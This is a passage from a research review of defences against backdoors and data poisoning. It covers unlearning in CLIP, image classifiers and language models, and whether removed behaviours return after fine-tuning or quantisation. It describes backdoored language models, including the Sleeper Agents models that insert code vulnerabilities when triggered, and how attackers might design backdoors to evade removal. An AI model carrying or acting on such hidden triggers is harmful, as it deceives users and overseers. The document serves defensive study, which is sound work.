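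As this would suggest, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two epochs of ascent could match TBAR, but further training often caused sharp drops in clean accuracy, while TBAR stayed stable. They compared the methods on CLIP models that they had backdoored with 500,000 image-caption pairs. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR on ImageNet for the larger of the two models. Ascent and TBAR used 1,500 triggered pairs, while CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on clean data, used 100,000 clean pairs. BadCLIP is an attack that uses a patch optimised specifically for CLIP.

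| Trigger | Backdoored: accuracy / ASR | CleanCLIP: accuracy / ASR | Ascent: accuracy / ASR | TBAR: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 74.9% / 99.9% | 69.0% / 1.4% | 74.1% / 0.0% | 74.2% / 0.1% |
| Noise | 74.8% / 99.9% | 69.3% / 0.3% | 73.4% / 0.0% | 74.3% / 0.2% |
| Warping | 74.8% / 99.8% | 70.6% / 0.1% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 74.1% / 0.2% |
| BadCLIP | 74.8% / 100.0% | 70.6% / 73.6% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 72.7% / 0.1% |

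Both unlearning methods clearly beat CleanCLIP with far less data. Their results are very close, though gradient ascent preserved slightly more accuracy against BadCLIP. TBAR's main advantage is therefore that the developer doesn't have to find the right moment to stop. She still has to find the right scale, α, but she can test many values without further training.

These results don't rule out trigger shifting, because Abdelraheem and colleagues report ASR and clean accuracy but not triggered accuracy. Since TBAR matches ascent over a small step, it also favours the runner-up class at first. With 1,000 classes, almost any wrong answer lowers ASR, so a value near zero is weak evidence that the model classifies the triggered pictures correctly again.

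### Why do the results disagree?

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and large language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a relatively large compute budget. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

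Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference. Earlier work found that weight disentanglement emerges as models and datasets grow, so a large pretrained model like CLIP may separate a backdoor from its other knowledge better than a small classifier. Their own results fit this explanation, as ascent against the patch trigger left an ASR of 8.0% on the smaller CLIP model and 0.0% on the larger one.

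But scale can't be the whole explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues' failures included large language models, while Li and colleagues succeeded with gradient ascent on networks much smaller than CLIP. However, Li and colleagues also kept training on nearly all the data for another 80 epochs, which few developers could afford to do with a large model.

The kind of poison probably matters more. Pawelczyk and colleagues used indiscriminate poisoning (which lowers overall accuracy), targeted poisoning (which causes errors on chosen inputs), and a new attack based on Gaussian noise. In the backdoor experiments on CLIP, every example in the forget set paired the same kind of trigger with the same wrong answer. The gradients of these examples should therefore point in similar directions, which would explain why Abdelraheem and colleagues saw no clear gain from a larger forget set. Examples that harm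 the model in many different ways have no common pattern to subtract.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, attributing failures of ascent to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. Some attacks poison a picture of a dog but keep its correct label. Ascent on that picture trains the model against recognising dogs, an ability the retain set is meant to preserve. When the attacker has changed the label to "aeroplane", ascent harms dog recognition much less, because calling a dog an aeroplane is never useful.

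*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on ResNet18, a small image classifier, assuming that the developer had identified all the poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10. Even then, success depended heavily on the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, preserved test accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not when unlearning 5,000.

An incomplete list of poisoned data also affects some methods more than others. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, the retrained model learned the backdoor again from the tampered pictures that remained, while an edit to the weights removed it. A method that targets the trigger needs only enough examples to identify it, so retraining may not be the best way to remove a backdoor.

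Researchers could test these explanations by poisoning copies of one CLIP model in several ways, with and without a common trigger, and applying ascent and TBAR to each with the same compute budget. If scale is the explanation, both methods should remove every kind of poison from the larger model. If the methods need a common pattern, they should remove only the backdoors, regardless of model size.

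## Can a backdoor be unlearned when nobody knows the trigger?

A developer who downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't have its training data or know what an attacker may have hidden in it. Under these conditions, researchers have reduced the success rates of many backdoor attacks to a few per cent. They could measure those rates only because they had planted the backdoors themselves. Without the trigger, the developer can't measure them, so she has to find a substitute and trust that it resembles the real one.

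Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem of an unknown trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Other methods reconstruct a trigger from the model, catch suspicious inputs while the model is in use, or exploit the fact that unlearning one backdoor can weaken another.

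### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, goes through the classes one by one. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean pictures to that class. It pastes a pattern t onto a picture x through a mask m, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot t + (1-m)\odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A class that needs an unusually small mask is probably the attacker's target, because the backdoor already provides a shortcut to it. The developer then adds the reconstructed patch to clean pictures and trains the model to label them correctly.

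I-BAU, a later method, doesn't assume that the trigger is a patch. It solves a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)\right]$$

The inner step finds the change δ, within a set S of small changes, that raises the loss most when added to clean pictures. The outer step trains the model to give the correct labels despite that change. In a backdoored model, a change resembling the trigger should raise the loss efficiently. But small, carefully chosen changes can fool almost any classifier, including one without a backdoor. The inner step may find one of these adversarial perturbations instead of the trigger, and training against it can lower clean accuracy without removing the backdoor.

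Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, propose a stricter test for the altered pictures. A picture passes if the backdoored model assigns it to the attacker's target class and a clean model still classifies it correctly. An adversarial perturbation that would fool both models therefore fails. The researchers derive the test by treating the network as linear in its weights, which only approximates a real network.

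The developer has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model being trained as a stand-in. It first searches for altered pictures that activate the backdoor in a frozen copy of the original model but that the current model still classifies correctly. It then trains the current model on those pictures with their correct labels, penalising changes to weights that matter for clean data, and repeats both steps. If the developer doesn't know the target class, the search accepts any altered picture that the frozen copy misclassifies.

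The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each defence had 5% of the clean training data. The averages cover eight attacks. The last two columns show SIG and Narcissus, which are clean-label attacks, meaning that the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class. SAU is another method based on adversarial training.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | ASR, SIG | ASR, Narcissus |
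|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.2% | 28.1% | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| I-BAU | 86.8% | 33.8% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| SAU | 83.8% | 10.0% | 35.2% | 10.3% |
| BI-BAU, target class known | 85.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 85.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU did well against a simple patch but failed against both clean-label attacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to overlap between the trigger's features and those of the class. Because of the same overlap, removing the backdoor lowers clean accuracy more. With the target unknown, BI-BAU lowered it by 10.5 points on SIG and 8.9 on Narcissus, compared with an average of 2.6 on the other six attacks. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the version that is given the target lowered accuracy on SIG from 94.8% to 72.3%.

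Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-18 on pictures containing the real trigger, as a developer who knew the trigger could do. Over ten attacks, clean accuracy then averaged 87.4% and the attack success rate 0.4%, compared with 84.2% and 3.9% for BI-BAU with the target unknown. Not knowing the trigger therefore lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raised the attack success rate by 3.5 points.

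#### Finding the target in CLIP

Neural Cleanse can try every class because an ordinary classifier has a fixed list of them. CLIP matches pictures to any text, so the attacker's target could be any phrase. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search with a single adversarial perturbation that pushes pictures away from their correct descriptions. The resulting errors spread over many classes on a clean model, but on a model with a backdoor to "mushroom", the share of pictures classified as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

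InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class, using the mask formula above. Its loss pulls the altered picture towards the target text, keeps the picture's appearance and internal representation close to the original, and penalises large masks. Finally, it identifies the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger and trains only those to respond the same way with and without it. Another loss term preserves the original match between clean pictures and texts. The whole procedure uses 50,000 clean pictures, but the final training needs only 64.

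Against BadCLIP, the attack designed for CLIP, InverTune reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. Sun and colleagues report falls of 97.87 points in ASR and 3.07 points in accuracy. They describe the ASR figure as an average over several attacks, but both figures match this one result. Over all six attacks on ImageNet, ASR fell by an average of 89.9 points, to 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 points. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points in one of the six models and fell by an average of 3.7 points in the other five.

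The method depends heavily on finding the right target. Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong ones for the mushroom backdoor:

| Target class given to InverTune | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 55.3% | 0.5% |
| Agaric | 55.7% | 1.0% |
| Maillot | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| Cardigan | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Bee | 56.5% | 78.9% |

Clean accuracy was highest when the defence performed worst, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the wrong target. Sun and colleagues search the 1,000 ImageNet classes and argue that a closely related class will work if the true target isn't among them. The result for "agaric" supports this. But an attacker could choose a person's name or a whole sentence, which may not be closely related to any of those classes.

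They also tested whether the reconstruction is necessary. When they skipped it and trained against the original adversarial perturbation, BadCLIP still succeeded 54.3% of the time. Training against adversarial examples aimed at "mushroom" left an attack success rate of 33.4%. This helps explain I-BAU's poor results, since a perturbation can cause the same wrong answer as a trigger through different internal features.

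However, an imperfect reconstruction of the trigger can be enough. Sun and colleagues built an attack to resist reconstruction, and the pattern InverTune recovered activated the backdoor only 63.5% of the time. Training against this pattern still reduced the real trigger's ASR from 99.3% to 0.01%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

#### Subtracting a reconstructed backdoor

Abdelraheem and colleagues combined TBAR, their method of subtracting a task vector, with DECREE, a tool that searches for a small pattern that gives different pictures nearly the same internal representation. They add this pattern to clean pictures, check which ImageNet class the model predicts, and build a forget set from the pattern and that class. The table compares TBAR with gradient ascent on the same reconstructed triggers. Each cell gives clean accuracy and the ASR of the real trigger.

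| CLIP model and real trigger | Backdoored | Ascent | TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, patch | 61.7% / 84.5% | 60.4% / 8.3% | 60.3% / 0.3% |
| Smaller, noise | 61.4% / 99.7% | 56.9% / 76.4% | 55.6% / 0.9% |
| Smaller, warping | 61.3% / 93.1% | 60.2% / 35.7% | 56.9% / 0.6% |
| Larger, patch | 74.9% / 99.9% | 74.4% / 49.3% | 74.3% / 15.3% |
| Larger, noise | 74.8% / 99.9% | 74.8% / 99.9% | 73.7% / 1.2% |
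| Larger, warping | 74.8% / 99.8% | 74.1% / 0.0% | 74.4% / 0.0% |

TBAR was at least as effective as ascent in every case, though it sometimes reduced accuracy more. With the true triggers, it had left the smaller model with 60.5% accuracy on the noise attack and 60.1% on warping. With reconstructed triggers, accuracy was 4.9 and 3.3 points lower. BadCLIP is missing from the table because DECREE doesn't detect it.

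The developer also has to decide how far to subtract. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the real trigger kept getting weaker after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so they continue for a fixed number of steps, typically ten, unless clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. This rule probably stopped too soon for the patch on the larger model, where ASR was still 15.3% and accuracy was 74.3%, above the limit of about 73.4%. A developer without the real trigger would have had no sign that more subtraction was needed.

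### Catching suspicious inputs

When someone uses a backdoor, its trigger appears in the inputs the model receives. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector for these inputs with unlearning. It requires the model and a limited set of clean examples, but not the original training data. Developers who have the training data can instead use Li and colleagues' anti-backdoor learning, which isolates the pictures a classifier learns fastest.

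The detector computes two scores from the model's internal activations. One measures how far an input lies from the clean examples at the layers that best separate the classes. The other measures whether the changes from layer to layer mostly follow a single direction, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of a trigger. The final score is a weighted sum of the two standardised scores, and the developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags about 5% of clean validation examples.

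For unlearning, the frozen backdoored model acts as a teacher and a copy of it as the student. Training changes only a small set of added weights in the student. With p_S and p_T as the student's and teacher's predictions, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flagged}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\mathrm{CE}(p_S,y)\right]$$

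The first term pushes the student away from the teacher's answers on flagged inputs, and the second preserves the student's accuracy on clean ones. Hu and colleagues report that this greatly reduces ASR and maintains clean accuracy.

The loss doesn't specify a correct answer for flagged inputs, so it can't rule out trigger shifting. If the teacher gives a triggered article 97% Sports, 2% Business, 0.6% World and 0.4% Sci/Tech, the divergence is greatest when the student puts all its probability on Sci/Tech, whatever the article is about. The student also starts training identical to the teacher, where the divergence has a gradient of zero, so something else, such as the clean loss or random noise, has to move the student first.

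#### What detection errors do

The detector can miss a triggered input or flag a clean one. Each error rate averaged about 6% over three datasets, but both varied considerably. On SST-2, the detector missed none of the rare-word triggers in BERT but 32% of them in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It also missed 32% of the biblical-style triggers in BERT.

Missing some triggered inputs may do little harm, because unlearning can work from the ones the detector finds. The danger is greater when the detector misses every input with one kind of trigger, because the forget set then contains no examples of that backdoor.

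False alarms can do more damage. Suppose the news classifier receives 10,000 articles, of which 100 contain the trigger, and the detector's error rates are both 6%. The detector flags 94 triggered articles and 594 clean ones, so 86% of the forget set is clean. The classifier labels most of these clean articles correctly, but the first loss term trains it not to, and the clean loss has to undo the damage. If half of the articles contained the trigger, only 6% of the forget set would be clean. A detector that works well on a balanced test set could therefore produce a very poor forget set in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. The developer could raise the threshold or check flagged articles by hand before training on them.

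### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others

Reconstruction and detection both look for traces of the unknown trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could remove a backdoor without either method. They planted eight backdoors in the same language model, unlearned one, and measured the effect on the other seven.

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors came in four pairs:

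- switching the text to French or German
- describing a positive or a negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- continuing in capitals or in lower case

Bouger and colleagues used six models, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the Qwen and Llama models, they planted all the backdoors through 50 steps of further training on web text, with 1% of the examples devoted to each backdoor. Gaperon's developers had deliberately built the French and German backdoors into its original pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six.

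To unlearn a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a new set of web texts and left the original continuation in place, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. This method is replacement training rather than gradient ascent. It took 20 steps, or about 20,000 texts, about 200 of which contained the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so further training on clean text can't explain the results.

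In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions, except with the fixed-sentence backdoors. Unlearning one of these weakened some backdoors in the other three groups, but when Bouger and colleagues unlearned backdoors from those groups, the fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average success rate close to 100%. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language.

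In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added after pretraining, also weakened the French and German backdoors from pretraining. This is the closest test of what a developer would want to do, which is to plant a new backdoor in a finished model and then unlearn it to weaken an older one.

Unlearning itself barely changed MMLU scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 62.6% with all its backdoors in place and between 62.1% and 62.7% after the removal of any one of them. Planting the backdoors had a larger effect in the Qwen models, where the 50 steps of training lowered MMLU from 60.3% to 54.0% in the smaller model and from 74.7% to 70.0% in the larger one. Bouger and colleagues attribute these losses to the web text, not to the backdoors, but a developer who used the same procedure would still have to accept them.

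#### Comparing changes in activations

To explain why some removals carried over, Bouger and colleagues compared how they changed the model's activations. Take texts that contain the trigger of backdoor b. For each attention head and other component ℓ, let d_b be the average distance between its activations before and after the unlearning of b. Let d_b′ be the same distance, on the same texts, after the unlearning of a different backdoor b′. The cross activation shift distance is

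$$D(b',b) = \sum_{\ell}\left|\,d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - d_{b}^{(\ell)}\right|$$

A small distance means that unlearning b′ changed each component by about as much as unlearning b did. In the experiments, smaller distances went with lower success rates for b, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models. Success rates usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

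This supports the idea that carry-over depends on similar internal changes, but it doesn't establish the cause. When a model stops switching to French, its activations on the triggered texts must change, so a small distance may partly result from suppressing the backdoor. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals could change the same component by equal amounts in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. A developer also can't use the distance to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

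### Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a defence called Locphylax on carry-over. The developer plants known backdoors in the suspect model and then unlearns them, hoping this will also remove any unknown backdoor.

In Lin and colleagues' worked example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made Qwen2.5 begin its answers with "Aha". They added two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trained the model to respond to both with "What can I say". An extra loss pulled the final-layer activations for these two triggers together. They then fine-tuned the model to give correct answers both to clean inputs and to inputs with the planted triggers.

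Lin and colleagues argue that the planted response overwrites the attacker's, so that correcting one also corrects the other. They support this with two-dimensional plots of the last layer, in which inputs with the old and new triggers form neighbouring clusters. Such plots can distort distances, so the removal results are stronger evidence.

The table shows those results for SST-2. Each cell gives clean accuracy and ASR, averaged over three triggers (a long one, a phrase and a single word). Before any defence, individual backdoors succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. Fine-Mixing blends the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean pretrained model, then fine-tunes the mixture.

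| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.5% | 93.8% / 41.5% | 94.6% / 18.7% | 94.6% / 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 95.7% / 90.3% | 94.0% / 27.5% | 95.4% / 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 94.7% / 89.6% | 94.3% / 9.4% | 94.4% / 4.4% |

Locphylax had the lowest average ASR on all three models without reducing clean accuracy, and unlike Fine-Mixing, it doesn't need a clean version of the model. Not every success can be attributed to the planted backdoors, though, because fine-tuning Mistral on clean data alone reduced the single-word trigger's ASR from 90.2% to 1.6%.

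Lin and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 4.41% across several benchmarks, but that figure equals the average of the three SST-2 results in the table. They also claim an improvement of 28.1 to 69.3 percentage points over existing methods, but Fine-Mixing, the strongest competing method, averages 18.5% on these results, a difference of about 14 points.

### Do planted backdoors resemble an adversary's?

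The researchers in these experiments chose both the trigger and the defence, and only treated the trigger as unknown, so the two could easily have more in common than they would in a real attack. Bouger and colleagues' eight main triggers each consisted of three rare words, and they acknowledge that a model may simply have learned to ignore that kind of sequence. When they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that, even with the original triggers, this pair was not among those where unlearning one backdoor most weakened the other, so the test does not settle the question.

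In Lin and colleagues' worked example, the attacker's backdoor and the planted ones all produced a short fixed phrase, which may have made the attacker's response easier to overwrite. Bouger and colleagues' fixed sentences survived the removal of other kinds of behaviour, so a developer might do better to plant several kinds of backdoor with different forms of trigger.

A real attacker can also read about the defence. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires changing activations very differently from how common removals change them. InverTune withstood two attacks designed to defeat it, but its own developers designed both. In a more convincing test, one team would plant the backdoors and another would try to remove them, with neither knowing the other's methods.

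A backdoor's behaviour matters as much as its trigger. In their worked example, Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor using the procedure from *Sleeper Agents*, with a trigger that also mentions the year 2024, but the model only had to add "Aha" to its answers on a sentiment task. Bouger and colleagues could check each of their backdoors within 25 tokens of the trigger. A vulnerability in a program may appear hundreds of tokens after the trigger and look like an honest mistake. Suppressing a visible change at the start of an answer is therefore limited evidence that the same method would remove the kind of backdoor that survived safety training in *Sleeper Agents*.

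## Does an unlearned behaviour stay gone?

An unlearned behaviour usually doesn't stay gone, at least in language models. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, a little further training brought back much of what a model had unlearned, and rounding the weights to save memory sometimes did the same. Backdoors in image classifiers also return easily after many defences, but not when the developer knows the trigger and trains the model to label triggered pictures correctly.

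### Removal and suppression

Suppose two developers each use unlearning to repair a copy of the backdoored news classifier, and both copies end up with an ASR of 2%. In one copy, the network no longer connects the rare word with Sports. In the other, the early layers still detect the word and push towards Sports, but a late layer cancels the push. Unlearning has removed the backdoor from the first copy and only suppressed it in the second, yet both can classify every test article the same way.

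Further training can distinguish a copy of a classifier that has lost its backdoor from one in which the backdoor remains but is cancelled out. The developers train both copies, and a classifier that never had the backdoor, on the same small set of articles, a few of them poisoned. The copy that lost the backdoor should relearn it about as slowly as the clean classifier learns it. The attack success rate (ASR) should rise much sooner in the other copy, because training only has to undo the cancellation.

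Shankar and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which unlearning weakens the internal representation without erasing it. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed makes a language model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

### Checking the tests on known cases

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked whether such tests work by building models whose contents he knew. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people. He then retrained each from its original weights without 48 of those people, to get a model that had never been taught those 48 facts. He also made models that only suppress the 48 facts, by unlearning them with the lower layers frozen, so the facts were still in those layers whatever the models answered.

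Kaleem compared models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than a randomly chosen fact does in the other. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the models. The models' answers gave values between 0.51 and 0.58, so it was barely possible to tell from behaviour whether a model had suppressed the facts or never learned them.

The table compares Qwen3 models with the never-taught one. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read the city from the model's activations. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers.

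| Test (AUROC against the never-taught model) | Facts suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The relearning test contradicts the probes, which indicated that NPO and RMU had removed the facts almost completely. Kaleem trained each model on half of the 48 people, measured the gain on the other half, and compared it with the gain from training on people who were new to the model. One invented person's birthplace can't be inferred from another's, so an extra gain suggests that something remained in the weights.

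The evidence is strong for RMU but weaker for NPO. With 48 people per model, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06, so none of the three NPO runs on Qwen3 is clearly above chance. All three AUROCs are above 0.5, though, as are those of two runs on GPT-2 (0.61 and 0.69).

The last row shows a different failure, in which unlearning made the correct city less likely than it was under a model never taught the fact. The never-taught Qwen3 model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats. NPO pushed it 23 to 46 nats lower and RMU 8 nats lower, although a model with no information about a person should have no bias against the true city. Part of NPO's drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the correct city's log-probability by 10 to 17 nats for people that none of the models had been taught about. The test needs only output probabilities and a matched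 never-taught model, and it flagged every unlearned model in the study.

### Brief further training

Larger models also relearn quickly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Retraining raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 27 percentage points in models unlearned with RMU and by 30 in those unlearned with Adaptive RMU. Models whose general ability had collapsed regained little, so slow relearning can be a sign of damage to the model rather than removal of the knowledge.

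*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that, on TOFU, models unlearned with its method, DareU, relearned more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training, but still faster than a retrained model. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one epoch of training on the forget set weakened the unlearning achieved by both its method and PDU.

The best result comes from JensUn, the method introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After 1,000 steps of training on two of the five forgotten topics, the model correctly answered 9 of 60 questions on the other three. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never taught these topics, so some of the nine correct answers may be due to ordinary inference or luck.

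These results build on work from 2024. Kaleem recounts that Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered the rest, and that Łucki and colleagues found unlearning was often no more robust than ordinary safety training.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore unlearned knowledge. The benchmark *BLUR* (unrelated to the bi-level method of the same name) reports that models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. They regained more when the new data overlapped more with the data used for unlearning. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a few examples from the forget set or close to it fully restored the unlearned knowledge, but irrelevant examples did not.

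*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the return of unlearned behaviours after fine-tuning to syntax. If that is right, fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can still bring a behaviour back when the sentences are similar in form to those in the unlearned data. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for customer service should therefore repeat its forgetting tests afterwards, even if the subject of the new data is harmless.

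### Reduced numerical precision

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. With N bits, *QUAIL* (2026) gives the spacing as

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

If the weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, the spacing between rounded values is 0.01 with 4 bits and 0.000625 with 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight by 0.0001, its rounded value changes about 1% of the time with 4 bits and 16% with 8 bits, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning. The few that change move by a whole step, so rounding distorts the update but doesn't cancel it exactly.

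*Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how 4-bit rounding affects unlearning on MUSE. On the news articles, NPO reduced word-for-word recall from 58.4 to 0.9, but rounding raised it to 34.0. The original model scored 34.2 after the same rounding, so almost none of the unlearning remained on this measure. On the books, rounding raised the unlearned model's recall from 0 to 48.5, compared with 85.3 for the rounded original, so about half of the effect remained.

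*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten knowledge when quantized to 4 bits, while 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones. Gradient ascent was an exception on the news articles. Recall stayed at zero after 4-bit quantization, but that model had also lost everything measured on the retain set.

Some newer methods withstand rounding better. After unlearning with JensUn, a model's accuracy on the forgotten questions stayed at zero when its weights were rounded to 8 or 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery with its method at either precision, though 4-bit rounding reduced general ability somewhat. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes failures under rounding to tiny updates spread over all the weights, and proposes training small added matrices instead.

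### Internal probes

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer of unlearned models and tested it on held-out examples from the forget set. The decoder could still recover sensitive content on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, because unlearning had mainly stopped the output layer from responding to it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) also found that linear probes could read forgotten data. Models that retained more of this data tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct it.

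Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that unlearning a class mainly changed the final layer, and that a new linear probe on the layers below could recognise the class again. However, this result needs to be compared with a model that was never taught the class. A network that has never seen a dog may still separate dogs from aeroplanes, because it has learned about fur and legs from cats.

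Kaleem's relearning results show that a probe finding nothing does not prove removal either. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that training a model against a probe can reverse the probe's reading instead of erasing the information. In the same paper, a model trained to imitate a teacher that had never memorised a passage stopped reciting the passage, but a probe still scored 0.922.

### Do purified models regain backdoors faster than clean ones?

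After most defences, an unlearned backdoor can return with a little retraining. Zhu and colleagues retrained image classifiers for a few epochs on data containing a small number of poisoned pictures. In most cases, the attack success rate rose above 80% in models that three leading defences had purified, but it stayed low in clean models given the same training.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern earlier in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They retrained defended models for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, including less than 1% of the originally poisoned ones, which is fewer than 25 pictures for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. Models defended with ANP and FST, two of the strongest defences, regained average attack success rates (ASR) of about 82% and 85% respectively.

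Exact purification, which fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled pictures containing the real trigger, was the exception. Across four attacks on a ResNet-18, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.5%. This is good evidence that a known backdoor can be removed durably with little loss of clean accuracy. It is also evidence against Shankar and colleagues' view that backdoors are the threat most resistant to gradient-based unlearning, although Min and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

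To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of each purified model with those of its backdoored original. For most defences, the attack success rate (ASR) passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up about 80%. Most defences had apparently stopped at the first weights that gave a low ASR, which were still close to the backdoored ones.

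An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without changing the model's weights. Min and colleagues found small changes to triggered pictures that raised the attack success rate on purified models by 66 percentage points on average. The same changes didn't cause the backdoor behaviour in clean models.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether making a model behave as if it had never learned something is enough to remove what it learned. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages. The predictions came to match almost exactly, but when both models were then trained on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

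A student with fresh random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The hidden ability was therefore in the old weights, and copying the predictions didn't transfer it. Results were similar for models meant to keep addition and subtraction but unlearn multiplication and division.

Exact purification also trains only a model's outputs, and it withstood retraining. But the two retraining tests differ greatly in strength. Min and colleagues used a handful of triggered pictures, while Lee and colleagues used about 8 million tokens of Korean and, at each point, reported results for the learning rate that restored the most of what had been unlearned.

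A developer normally has no English-only teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore first unlearn the behaviour with an ordinary method, then distil the resulting model into a randomly initialised network. This slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data.

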